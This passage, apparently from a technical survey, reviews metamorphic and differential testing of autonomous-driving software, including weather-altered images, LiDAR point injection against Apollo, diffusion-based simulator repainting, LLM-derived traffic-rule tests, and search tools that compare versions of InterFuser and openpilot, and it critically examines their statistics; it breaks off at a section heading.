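| Network | Snow, 10° | Snow, 40° | Rain, 10° | Rain, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

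Autumn and Chauffeur had both finished above Rwightman in the competition, so accuracy on clear footage did not predict stability in bad weather. Autumn's results look odd, though, because it had the same 5,279 errors in rain at every tolerance. Each of those errors therefore exceeded 40 degrees, on recordings where the human never steered more than 25 degrees either way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is the way the test images were generated. Autumn steers from optical flow, the apparent movement between frames, rather than from the picture itself. The generator repaints each frame separately, so any flicker in the painted rain would look like movement. If that is what happened, many of the 5,279 errors would disappear in real rain, which changes more regularly from frame to frame.

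### Laser scans

With laser scans, the rule can sometimes be exact. Apollo's obstacle detection uses a map to discard laser points outside the road area and then looks for obstacles among the rest. A few extra points outside that area, which might come from dust, insects or sensor noise, should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo detects in the source scan and O′ is the set it detects in the follow-up scan, the relation is

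O ⊆ O′

In 2018, testers randomly selected 1,000 scans that Baidu had recorded from a car, added 10 random points outside the road area of each, and ran Apollo on the scans before and after the change. They then did the same with 100 and 1,000 added points. For simplicity, they checked only whether Apollo detected fewer obstacles after the change. It did in 2.7% of scans with 10 added points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000. A scan normally holds more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1% of the data. In one case, adding 10 points caused Apollo to stop detecting a pedestrian.

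These results are more convincing than the steering results because they don't depend on a tolerance or a subjective judgment. An insect 100 metres away should not make the system miss a pedestrian. The error rates may be too low, since the obstacle count would stay the same if Apollo missed a pedestrian but detected a car that wasn't there. However, the test left out Apollo's scan-to-scan tracking, which might keep track of an obstacle despite a single missed detection. Baidu confirmed the fault within ten days and suggested training the detector on altered scans.

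Later work extended the method. *LiRTest* applies geometric changes and simulated weather to laser scans. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) found that Apollo's camera-based obstacle detection became inconsistent when they changed the brightness of particular parts of a scene.

### Repainting a simulator while the car drives

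A generator like the one for snow needs new footage and new training for each kind of weather. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, can follow a written instruction instead. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) placed such models between a simulator and the driving system. The simulator renders the view from the car, the diffusion model repaints it as, say, a forest or a dust storm, and the system steers from the repainted view. The simulator then moves the car along the original road, which makes the test closed-loop. The relation being tested is that a system that stays on the road in the plain simulator should also stay on it in the repainted one.

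The study compared three ways of repainting simulator images. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a sentence such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road pixels, which the simulator can identify exactly, and replaces everything else. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then adds some noise to the whole image and removes it, using the edges in the original image as a guide, so that the road blends in with its new surroundings.

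Any of these methods can go wrong, and instruction editing in particular can bend or widen the road. Baresi and colleagues therefore added an automatic validator. A separate network marks the road pixels in the original and repainted images, and the validator scores the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1 and rejects any repainted image that scores below 0.9. They chose this threshold using 150 images of straight roads, left turns and right turns, and preferred losing some good images to accepting bad ones. The validator rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% of those from refinement and under 1% of those from plain inpainting.

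To check the validator, people judged whether the road was the same in each of 108 pairs of images. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper gives a false-positive figure of 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. For a tester, it matters more that the validator accepted 3 of the 23 bad images (13%). It also rejected a quarter of the good images, but that only wastes time. In these tests it compared only the shape of the road, so it would have accepted an image with an invented car beside the lane.

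The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image. To avoid this delay, Baresi and colleagues trained a small network for each condition to imitate the diffusion model's output. The small networks took about 12 milliseconds per image, and the length of a test drive rose only from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes.

They tested four lane-keeping networks under nine repainted conditions and counted collisions and departures from the lane:

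| Network | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 |

The three methods produced 600 failures in total, compared with 31 under the simulator's own weather and times of day. But 411 of the 600 came from instruction editing, whose images people rated as the least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that poor realism may have misled the networks. The other two methods together produced 189 failures, still well above the simulator's 31. The transformer, a newer design than the other three networks, failed about as often with the most realistic images as with the least realistic.

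A smaller trial used the CARLA simulator and InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system that steers using three cameras and a laser scanner. The repainting also had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. InterFuser committed no infractions in ten scenarios with the original graphics. With repainted camera views and unchanged laser data, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles.

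### Turning traffic rules into tests

People wrote all of these relations by hand, and most of them only require the driving to stay the same. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive relations from traffic rules, including rules that require the car to change how it drives. It took 38 rules from German rulebooks and 72 from Californian ones.

The tool AutoMT has three agents. The first gives each traffic rule to three language models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B), which rewrite it in a fixed form. A rule about stopping at red lights becomes: given that the car approaches an intersection, when AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down. The only permitted outcomes are slowing down, turning left, turning right and carrying on as before. ChatGPT-4o then answers three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether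 the traffic rule supports it, and AutoMT keeps the version with the fewest "no" answers.

A second agent describes the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects in a recorded clip, and adds the recorded speed and steering. The third agent searches the stored relations for one that fits this description, favoring those it has used least. It then edits the image, using FLUX.1-Fill to paint in new objects and InstructPix2Pix to change the weather or light. Editing each frame separately would cause flicker, so a video model called VISTA generates a short clip from the edited image.

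Liang and colleagues applied this to 217 clips from Germany and 167 from California, each ten frames long. They tested six driving models that predict both steering and speed. Four of the models, including PilotNet and Epoch, use single frames as input, and the other two use several frames. All six were trained on the same combined data.

In the first of three baselines, a language model invented a relation for each clip without access to any traffic rules. In the second, it had the rules but no fixed vocabulary. The third picked at random from nine relations that experts had written for earlier studies. A follow-up clip counted as valid if it passed automatic checks that the road type had not changed, the relation made sense and the edit was visible.

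| Method | Valid clips, Germany | Valid clips, California |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% |
| Language model, no traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| Language model, traffic rules, no fixed vocabulary | 31.5% | 19.6% |
| Nine expert relations | 50.4% | 38.8% |

Averaged over both regions, AutoMT did no better than the expert relations at producing valid clips. Its advantage was variety, with 46 different kinds of change against nine, including dust storms, collisions ahead and a school bus with flashing lights. It also found more violations for every model in both regions:

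| Driving model | AutoMT, Germany | Expert relations, Germany | AutoMT, California | Expert relations, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | 19.1% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Epoch | 9.1% | 4.9% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| ResNet101 | 25.7% | 11.4% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| VGG16 | 27.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| CNN3D | 18.2% | 16.3% | 11.6% | 8.9% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20.55 percentage points is relative to one of the language-model baselines. Compared with the expert relations, the largest gain was about 14 points and the average was about 5.

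For each clip, AutoMT uses the variance among the six driving models' predictions to set a lower and an upper tolerance bound. When the rule requires the car to slow down, a model's predicted speed in the follow-up clip must fall below the lower bound. When the rule requires the car to carry on, predicted speed and steering must both stay between the bounds.

A model's result therefore depends on which other models the tester includes, and one erratic model can change the results of the other five. Suppose the models drive at about 10 metres per second in the source clip, and one of them slows to 9 when a pedestrian appears. If the six models agree closely, the lower bound might be 9.5, and that model passes. If they vary more, the bound could be 8, and the same response counts as a violation. When the rule is that the car should carry on, a wide spread makes the test easier instead.

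### Comparing several models on one follow-up input

Any of these tests can serve to compare driving systems. The tester needs to keep everything except the system fixed:

1. Record every system's output on the source input.
2. Generate one follow-up input and save it. Image generators involve randomness, so a fresh run for each system would give them different images.
3. Check that the saved image is valid before looking at any system's response to it.
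4. Run all the systems on the saved image and apply the same relation to each, with the same tolerance in degrees.
5. Note which systems break the relation, and also compare their follow-up outputs with one another.

Suppose three steering networks, A, B and C, receive the same source image and three altered versions of it, and the relation allows the steering angle to change by up to 5 degrees.

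| Image | A | B | C | Networks that break the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 4° | 5° | 6° | |
| Fog | 5° | 6° | 15° | C |
| Large rotation | 14° | 15° | 15° | A, B and C |
| Glare | 0° | 5° | 10° | none |

In the fog, only C breaks the relation. Since A and B satisfy it on the same image, the image is less likely to be the problem, and an engineer should look at C. After the large rotation, all three networks break the relation but still agree with one another, so a differential test on the rotated image alone would have found nothing. The rotation most likely changed the right answer, although a shared error would look the same.

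The glare shows the opposite case. Each network stays within its 5-degree limit, but A and C move in opposite directions, and the gap between them grows from 2 to 10 degrees. Only comparing the networks with each other detects this.

The early studies' counts allow only a rough comparison of this kind, because *DeepTest* gave each network a different tolerance. If Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch all received the same foggy images, Chauffeur and Epoch together failed on at most 336 of them, so at least 3,776 of Rambo's 4,112 failures were on images that both of the others handled. On the same assumption for rain, Chauffeur alone failed on at least 559 images. The foggy and rainy images behind these failures were therefore still readable, and no network was the weakest in both conditions.

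Liang and colleagues ran six models on the same clips but reported a separate violation rate for each, which doesn't show how often one model failed where the others passed. In a closed-loop test such as the repainted simulator, the systems drive on the same road in the same weather but soon receive different images. Yousefizadeh and colleagues combine metamorphic and differential testing in a search over simulated traffic.

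### When the test is at fault

A violation points to a fault in the driving system only if the relation's assumption about the right answer still holds after the transformation, and with large rotations it often doesn't. *DeepTest* therefore drops a setting, such as rotation by 30 degrees, if it changes the network's average error by more than a chosen amount. But if a network failed on every slightly blurred image, this filter would discard those images and hide a serious weakness. Running several networks would help, because a setting that raises only one network's error has probably not changed the right answer.

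The early tests assume that a driver would steer the same way in snow as in sunshine. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because less grip may call for different steering, but they kept "winter" among their nine conditions. *CLAP* (2026) uses a newer editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to make driving frames look rainy or dusky for training and evaluation, and keeps the path from the original frame as the correct one. This assumes more than keeping a steering angle does, because a planned path also fixes the car's speed, and many drivers would slow down in the rain.

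Poor images are still common, and more than half of AutoMT's follow-up clips failed the automatic checks, usually because the intended change wasn't visible. Fifteen licensed drivers rated 118 clips that had passed, giving them an average of 3.6 out of 5 for realism. In one clip, the editing model had removed some trees while adding pedestrians. In another, an added traffic light was blurred. *DILLEMA* (2025), which also generates test images with diffusion models, had people check whether the roads, vehicles and pedestrians in its driving scenes were preserved, rather than just the shape of the road. In its general sample of 300 altered images, people still classified 99.7% correctly.

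An automatic check can also reject images for the wrong reason. A later version of the snow-and-rain tool used features from an image classifier to measure how far a new image was from the network's training images. This distance is a doubtful measure of realism, since a realistic snow scene is far from anything in a set of sunny recordings. Stocco and colleagues rebuilt the method to predict when a simulated car was about to crash or leave the road, and their own method did much better, with roughly a third of the false-alarm rate. That result is only indirect evidence against the distance check, because predicting crashes is a different task from checking test images.

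Finally, the relation itself can be wrong. Three experts agreed with over 93% of AutoMT's relations. One of the exceptions required a car to slow down at a new 50 km/h sign, even if it was already driving below that speed. Another required a car to keep its current speed at a green light, which is wrong for a stationary car. AutoMT's matching step should avoid pairing such relations with unsuitable clips.

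The drivers' judgments of the 118 clips suggest that many doubtful cases remain. In 66.2% of cases, they agreed with AutoMT about whether a model's response was acceptable. In 14.8%, AutoMT reported a violation and the drivers saw none, for example when a model kept its speed in snow. These cases make up about a third of the violations AutoMT reported. In 19%, the drivers objected to a response that AutoMT had passed. For example, one model slowed for a red light, as the relation required, when it should have stopped. The drivers also often disagreed with one another, so their judgments are not a firm standard either.

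A system can also pass because it ignores the scene. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the camera input hardly changed some planners' open-loop scores, because those scores depended largely on the car's own motion. A planner that ignored its cameras would choose the same path in fog, snow or complete darkness, so it would pass every relation that requires the driving to stay the same. Detecting this requires relations in which the driving must change, such as slowing down when a pedestrian steps into the road.

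## Searching simulated traffic for situations where two versions diverge

Recorded footage limits a tester to the traffic that a car happened to meet. In a simulator, the tester can choose where pedestrians stand, how fast other cars drive and what the weather is, and can put two versions of a driving system into the same situation. Developers often need such comparisons because retraining a system may improve its driving in some situations and worsen it in others. But a simulator can run only a few hundred situations in a working day, and the number of possible situations is enormous.

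Yousefizadeh and colleagues built a tool called CoCoMagic to search for situations where two versions respond differently to the same change, such as the arrival of fog. It extends CoCoMEGA, which Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues used to test a single version in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024).

### Scenarios and perturbations

A test case in CoCoMagic consists of a scenario and a perturbation. The scenario is a list of numbers and categories in five groups:

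- the ego vehicle, which is the car under test, with its model, position, direction and speed
- the waypoints that mark its route
- global attributes, such as weather and brightness
- static objects, such as traffic signs and obstacles, each with a type, position and direction
- dynamic objects, such as cars and pedestrians, which also have a speed

The perturbation is a sequence of changes that turns this source scenario into a follow-up scenario. It has one slot for each metamorphic relation under test, and at least one slot must contain a change. Suppose the four relations are that the car should slow down when a pedestrian appears ahead, when another vehicle appears ahead, when it starts to rain and when night falls. One perturbation might put a pedestrian on the crosswalk and change clear weather to rain, leaving the other two slots empty.

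All relations in a search must share the same output relation, in this case that the car slows down. Otherwise, a perturbation that combines several changes would have no single scoring method.

### Scoring the difference between two versions

CoCoMagic first measures how far each version breaks the relation. If speed has to fall by at least a share θ, CoCoMEGA's formula for the violation at one moment is

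v₂ − (1 − θ) · v₁

Here v₁ is the speed in the source scenario and v₂ is the speed in the follow-up scenario. A positive result is a violation. Averaging over the relevant part of the drive gives the extent of violation, E. For a scenario s and a perturbation q, the search then tries to maximize

Diff(s, q) = | max(E_new(s, q), 0) − max(E_old(s, q), 0) |

Suppose speed in fog must be at most 90% of speed in clear weather, and both versions drive at 40 km/h in clear weather, so the limit in fog is 36 km/h. The old version slows to 30 km/h and satisfies the relation, while the new one slows only to 38 km/h and breaks it by 2 km/h. The violations are 0 and 2, so the score is 2. If the formula didn't replace negative values with zero, the old version would contribute −6 and the score would be 8, mostly because the old version slowed down more than required.

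The next table adds two more situations, again with both versions driving at 40 km/h in clear weather.

| Situation | Old version in fog | New version in fog | Old violation | New violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 km/h | 38 km/h | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 42 km/h | 42 km/h | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 32 km/h | 24 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search on either version alone would rank B highest, because the violations are largest there. B may be the most dangerous of the three situations, but the update changed nothing there. Separate searches for each version could both end up in situations like B and miss A. A plain differential test on the speeds would rate A and C equally, because the gap is 8 km/h in both, even though neither version breaks the relation in C.

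The score is an absolute difference, so an improvement scores as high as a deterioration of the same size, and the tester has to check afterwards which version did worse. The score also depends on how much a version's speed changes rather than on the speed itself. Suppose the old version drives at 50 km/h in clear weather and 45 km/h in fog, while a more cautious new version drives at 36 km/h in both. The new version breaks the relation by 3.6 km/h and counts as worse, although it is 9 km/h slower in the fog.

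A drive produces a series of speeds, and the source and follow-up drives soon get out of sync. CoCoMEGA aligns them with dynamic time warping, which pairs moments with similar speeds, keeps them in order and limits how far any moment can shift. Stopping a little earlier in one drive therefore doesn't count as a large violation, but the alignment may also hide late braking, which can be the fault a tester is looking for. CoCoMEGA then averages only over a critical interval. For an added pedestrian, this is the time when the pedestrian is close enough that the car should be slowing down, and for a change in the weather, it is the whole drive.

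### Evolving two populations together

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, scores them and produces new candidates from the best ones. CoCoMagic keeps two populations, one of scenarios and one of perturbations, and scores them in pairs. This approach, called cooperative co-evolution, splits one very large search into two smaller ones.

Keeping scenarios and perturbations in separate populations also lets the search reuse half of a good test case. A pedestrian stepping out in the rain may make the two versions behave differently at several junctions. In a single population, that perturbation would score poorly and probably be discarded if it were paired with an unsuitable scenario. With two populations, the search can try it with other scenarios first. CoCoMagic therefore gives each scenario or perturbation the highest score it has achieved with any partner. An average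 would penalize a perturbation that works very well in only one kind of scene.

Every pair requires four drives, since each version has to drive both the source and the follow-up scenario. To save time, CoCoMagic tries new candidates only with a small archive of partners from the other population, and it doesn't repeat pairs it has already run. One generation of the search goes as follows:

1. Run the new pairs in the simulator and compute their scores.
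2. Give each scenario and perturbation its best score as its fitness. Lower the fitness of candidates that are too far from previously recorded traffic, and cancel the fitness of near-copies of better candidates.
3. Refill the two archives.
4. Select parents by tournament: draw three candidates at random and keep the fittest.
5. Combine the parents by crossover. Two scenarios exchange weather, brightness, objects and road users, but each keeps its own ego vehicle and route. Two perturbations exchange details slot by slot, such as the positions of the pedestrians they add.
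6. Mutate some of the offspring. This shifts numbers slightly, replaces categories at random, and adds or removes objects. In a perturbation, it can also switch a slot on or off.

Steps 2 and 3 need a measure of how different two scenarios are. For a numerical attribute, CoCoMagic divides the difference by the permitted range, so speeds of 30 and 50 km/h differ by 0.2 if the range is 0 to 100. If the categories differ, such as a car in one scenario and a motorcycle in the other, it adds a fixed amount. To compare scenes with several objects, it matches each object with the most similar one in the other scene and combines the distances.

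The fittest candidate takes the first place in each archive, and the candidates that add the most diversity fill the rest, even if their fitness is low. For CoCoMEGA, Yousefizadeh and colleagues measure diversity with Pure Diversity, which adds up how much each member differs from the others, starting with the most unusual. They chose it over two simpler measures. One measures only how evenly the members are spaced, so a tight but regular cluster scores well. The other depends only on the most extreme members.

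### Staying close to recorded traffic

A search that only maximizes differences can drift towards strange scenes that no car is likely to meet. CoCoMagic counters this with a collection of scenes from earlier drives. If a test case's distance D from the nearest recorded scene exceeds a threshold δ, the tool divides its fitness by

e^(c(D − δ))

Yousefizadeh and colleagues set c = 6.66, so a test case that exceeds the threshold by 0.1 loses about half its fitness, and one that exceeds it by 0.5 loses more than 96%.

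D is the smaller of the source and follow-up scenarios' distances, so there is no penalty when the source is an ordinary street, even if the perturbation adds a pedestrian in an implausible place.

A tester can also draw the starting population of scenarios from the recorded scenes instead of generating it at random. The search then begins with ordinary traffic and changes it step by step.

### Two versions of InterFuser

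Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested CoCoMagic in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser, the end-to-end system from the repainting trial. The old version was the model InterFuser's developers released. The researchers made the new version by retraining that model on additional data they generated with the developers' tools. This imitates a routine update, but they do not report whether the new version was better or worse overall.

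They used 11 relations from earlier studies. Five require the car to slow down, for example when a pedestrian appears at the roadside or day turns to night. The other six require the steering to stay the same when, say, an obstacle becomes larger or faster.

The two baselines were random search and a standard genetic algorithm, which used the same score but kept each scenario and its perturbation together in a single population. Every search had a budget of 500 scenario evaluations, and the researchers ran each method ten times. The populations had five members and the archives three, which is small for an evolutionary search but reflects the cost of about two minutes per test case. The main comparison used the realism penalty and a random starting population. These are its results for the speed relations:

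| | CoCoMagic | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Highest severity | 3.80 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| Average hours per search | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

Severity is the value of Diff, counting only test cases where it is at least 0.25. The paper doesn't give a unit for Diff. If it is metres per second, which CARLA uses, the average difference CoCoMagic found was about 5.6 km/h. The baselines took longer mainly because they generated more impossible scenes, such as two objects in the same place, which the simulator rejected.

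In one divergence, the car crosses an intersection in clear weather. The perturbation adds rain and a pedestrian on the crosswalk. The old version slows and stops at a safe distance, while the new one keeps its speed and passes close to the pedestrian. The score is 1.14, which is below average, so even a modest score can reflect an alarming change in behaviour.

The researchers counted a divergence as distinct only if it met a minimum severity and its test case was at least a minimum distance from the others. At a severity of 1.5 and a distance of 1.6, CoCoMagic found nearly twice as many by the end of the budget as either the genetic algorithm or random search. They also measured the area under the curve of distinct divergences against budget, which is larger when a method finds them early. CoCoMagic's area was on average 126% larger than the genetic algorithm's and 169% larger than random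 search's. The genetic algorithm did better only when the required distance was large and mild divergences also counted.

The speed relations exposed divergences far more often than the steering relations. With the speed relations, 296 of the 1,068 test cases that CoCoMagic evaluated scored above 0.2, after repeat runs ruled out about one alarm in eight as a product of the simulator's randomness. With the steering relations, only 63 of 1,555 did. Both counts include near-duplicates. A developer who tested only the steering relations would have seen far fewer effects of this update. CoCoMagic's lead over the baselines was similar in both groups.

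The statistical tests favour CoCoMagic, but the p-values need some care. A Mann–Whitney test on average severity gave p < 10⁻¹⁰ against the genetic algorithm and p < 10⁻⁴ against random search. Comparing ten run averages with ten others can't give a p-value below about 10⁻⁵, so the p < 10⁻¹⁰ result must come from individual test cases or from combining several tests. Test cases in the same run often descend from one another, so they aren't independent evidence. For the area under the curve, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p < 0.01 against both baselines.

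More importantly, the experiment doesn't test the main argument for direct comparison of versions. The genetic algorithm also used the differential score, so CoCoMagic's advantage over it shows the value of using two populations. Showing the value of the score would have required running CoCoMEGA on each version separately and counting the divergences found.

They did test the two measures for realism:

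| Realism penalty | Starting population | Distance from recorded scenes | Average severity | Change in distinct divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Random | 2.94 | 1.41 | |
| Yes | Random | 2.73 | 1.35 | −4% |
| No | Recorded | 1.89 | 1.20 | −21% |
| Yes | Recorded | 1.55 | 0.91 | −34% |

(CoCoMagic's average is 1.35 here rather than 1.55 because this comparison left out only test cases below 0.1.)

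Most of the gain in realism came from the starting population, and the penalty alone added little. Only the two together reduced average severity by a statistically significant amount. A team deciding whether to release an update might accept lower severity, since a mild fault in ordinary traffic can matter more than a severe one in a scene that almost never occurs.

Here, "realistic" means similar to roughly 800 scenes recorded during InterFuser's own drives in CARLA, in four towns and eight kinds of weather. Such a test case resembles CARLA's usual traffic, but not necessarily a real street. A company could use recordings from its own cars instead.

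### Explaining where the versions differ

A search like this leaves the developer with hundreds of test cases, each with dozens of attributes. CoCoMagic summarizes them with RuleFit, an older statistical method. RuleFit trains many small decision trees to predict the difference between the versions and turns the paths through the trees into yes-or-no rules. It then fits a linear model to the rules and the original attributes, discarding most of them in the process. The coefficient of each remaining rule shows how much the predicted difference changes when the rule applies.

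Yousefizadeh and colleagues trained RuleFit on test cases from all their searches, 1,967 with a difference between the versions and 606 without one. These are some of the rules from one run, in their plain-language versions:

| Condition | New version |
|---|---|
| The car is moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left is extremely close | Worse |
| Pedestrians ahead are very close and all of them are moving | Worse |
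| The car is moving and a static obstacle ahead is extremely close | Worse |
| A pedestrian on the left is moving towards the right | Better |
| The car is moving slowly and it is very dark | Better |

Several rules can apply to the same scene. A pedestrian who steps out from the left, immediately beside a slow car, fits both the first and fourth rules, and the model adds their opposite effects. The rules are correlations within the search results, so they can help developers choose which scenes to test next, but they don't identify what in the network causes a divergence. How often a rule applies also depends on the search. One rule covered 5.74% of the divergences, but this figure doesn't measure how often its conditions occur on the road.

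The RuleFit model's predictions were off by 0.71 on average, which is a large error when the average severity in these searches was between 0.91 and 1.55. A random forest and boosted trees did only slightly better, with errors of 0.68 and 0.67, and they used about 1,000 and 2,000 decision paths, compared with RuleFit's roughly 29 rules of two conditions each. The researchers also report that every divergence matched at least one rule. That isn't hard to achieve with 29 short rules, and it doesn't show that the rules separate divergences from harmless cases.

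Four industry engineers rated the ten most important rules from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.0 for how easy the rules were to understand and 3.8 for how much they helped in deciding what to test. These ratings support using the rules to guide further testing, although nobody checked whether the rules helped the engineers find a fault.

### How far the InterFuser results carry

The experiment covers one system family, one simulator and one update, which was retraining on more data. Other kinds of update, such as a new network design or a new rule in the planner of a modular stack, might produce divergences that are easier or harder to find. The ten repetitions measure how much the search varies, but not how much the results would vary between updates.

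Some of the relations are also open to doubt. One requires the steering to stay the same when the car's starting position changes while it is avoiding an obstacle, and the researchers' example of such a change is starting in another lane. A car in another lane may not need to avoid the obstacle, so a good driver would steer differently. If the new version breaks this relation and the old one doesn't, the new version may be the one that drives sensibly. Yousefizadeh and colleagues asked experts to assess the violations that CoCoMEGA found, and the experts judged most of them to be real safety risks. However, these were violations by a single version, not differences between versions.

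*Drivora* (2026) should make it easier to repeat the search on other systems. It presents shared software for search-based testing that connects 12 driving systems through one interface and can run many scenarios in parallel. The paper leaves broad evaluations of those systems to future work. The same score could in principle compare unrelated systems, but retrained versions of one system have the advantage of identical sensors and controls.

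### Several copies of one system in the same scene

CoCoMagic gives no score to a mistake that both versions make equally. Putting several copies of one system on the same road can expose such a mistake, because two cars with the same flaw may crash into each other.

Huai, Chen and colleagues, in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, used this idea for a different purpose, to ensure that the tested system is to blame for the collisions they find. In most simulated traffic, the other cars follow a script, and if one of them runs into the back of the tested car, the collision reveals nothing about the tested system. Their tool, DoppelTest, has a separate copy of Apollo control every vehicle, so when two vehicles collide, at least one copy must have driven badly.

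DoppelTest gives each copy of Apollo the positions of the other copies as if its own sensors had detected them. This bypasses the perception module and tests the prediction and planning modules. An evolutionary search varies the number of cars and pedestrians, their routes and starting times, and the timing of the traffic lights. It favors scenes in which road users come close together, have crossing routes, make many different decisions and break rules. The tool checks for cars that collide, run red lights, fail to stop at stop signs or fail to find a route.

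In 240 hours of testing on a map of a Californian street, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues reviewed them by hand and rejected 42, all collisions in which a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car. The pedestrians still followed a script, so the argument about blame didn't apply to them. The other 123 violations fell into eight types. The most common were failing to react when another road user changed direction (41), rolling through a stop sign (33) and failing to recognize a slow-moving obstacle (19).

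One of the collisions involved three copies. The first car had stopped, and the second pulled into the oncoming lane to pass it but halted halfway to give way to the third. The third car, its lane blocked, tried to go around the second, then stopped too. The second car then returned to its own lane and hit the first, which had started moving again. Cars that follow fixed scripts would be unlikely to produce this sequence, because it depends on each driver reacting to the others.

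For comparison, the researchers spent another 240 hours running random scenes with one copy of Apollo and scripted cars that drove at constant speed. These scenes produced 1,109 collisions, and the researchers judged the scripted car to be at fault in all of them. In 1,097, it hit Apollo from behind. The contrast is a good reason not to rely on raw collision counts. It doesn't show that DoppelTest beats other search tools, because Huai and colleagues did not run any. They say those tools depend on a simulator that is no longer maintained.

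Copies can also avoid crashing because they share a fault. If every car rolled through stop signs in the same predictable way, they might all get through safely. DoppelTest found its 33 rolling stops only because it checked the stop-sign rule separately. A collision between copies also doesn't show whether the fault is new, so a developer who wants to know that still has to test the previous version.

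### Metamorphic results as a guide for other searches

CoCoMEGA and CoCoMagic use the size of a metamorphic violation to choose the next test, instead of only checking relations after a test has run. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) describes CREAD, a tool that uses similar feedback with a language model. The model writes traffic scenarios that include a disturbance such as fog or darkness. The simulator runs each scenario with and without the disturbance, and a validator checks whether the disturbance led to disproportionately more collisions, near-misses or other faults. A coordinating program uses these results to choose which scenarios to vary next.

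They compared CREAD with the same components without feedback and with the scenario generator alone. The numbers are failures per 100 scenarios:

| Set-up | Highway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and validator, with feedback | 52 | 52 |
| Generator and validator, no feedback | 14 | 58 |
| Generator alone | 12 | 38 |

Feedback made a large difference on the highway but almost none in the roundabout. The last two rows also suggest that chance strongly affects the results. The number of failures found in the roundabout rose from 38 to 58 when a validator was added without feedback, even though such a validator can't influence which scenarios come next. Each set-up ran for only 50 iterations per environment, and the language model may by chance have written harder scenarios in one series than in the other.

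Gu and colleagues describe this as work in progress. They tested a simple rule-based driver in HighwayEnv, a lightweight simulator without cameras, where "fog" means errors in the car's estimates of its own position and speed and of nearby traffic. Because they tested only one driver, their search looks for failures rather than differences between versions. To find differences, CREAD would have to run two drivers on each pair of scenarios and favor pairs where only one driver handles the disturbance badly.

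## Choosing recorded footage and deciding which disagreements matter

Instead of generating new inputs, a tester can run several versions of a driving system over footage from public driving datasets and keep the frames on which they differ. These datasets contain huge numbers of real camera frames, including odd scenes that nobody would think of building in a simulator. Every version receives identical images, and nobody has to check whether the images look real. Sorting the results is the hard part, because two versions will differ at least slightly on almost every frame.

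### Five versions of openpilot on public footage

Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2025), in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*, built a framework called DiffTest4AV for this sorting. They expected public datasets to speed up the search for rare failures, and they used disagreement between versions in place of an oracle. Three steps reduce the raw differences to a short list:

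1. A statistical analysis picks out meaningful differences in behaviour. A difference alone means little, since both outputs may be acceptable.
2. A severity measure judges how important each difference is. There are far too many rare situations to examine one by one, so people should start with the worst.
3. A sequential analysis checks that the difference lasts over consecutive frames. A driving system issues new commands many times a second, so a single bad output hardly moves the car before the next one replaces it.

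The statistical step is useful because the usual size of a disagreement can depend on the type of road. Suppose two versions usually differ by about half a degree on straight roads and by several degrees at junctions. A gap of 3 degrees would then be unusual on a straight road but normal at a junction, and a fixed tolerance would treat both the same.

The persistence check, which requires three flagged frames in a row, also removes some of the statistical test's false alarms. If the test wrongly flags one frame in a thousand, a dataset of a million frames yields about 1,000 false alarms. The check would remove practically all of them if errors on neighbouring frames were independent. It removes fewer because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm on one frame will often cause one on the next.

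Woodlief and colleagues applied the framework to five versions of openpilot, using three image datasets. It detected disagreements that were severe, statistically well supported and long-lasting, which shows that the approach works on a commercial product and not only on small research networks. But the test was open-loop, and no version of openpilot was steering the cars in the recordings, so the disagreements are only potential failures on the road.

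Some disagreements may come from the footage. Openpilot normally runs on comma.ai's own camera device, so a dataset filmed through a different lens or from a different height could affect one version more than another. New versions also tend to repeat earlier versions' mistakes, and the comparison misses mistakes that versions share. The framework's software is public, so other teams can repeat the comparison on newer versions.

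### How tolerance and persistence change the result

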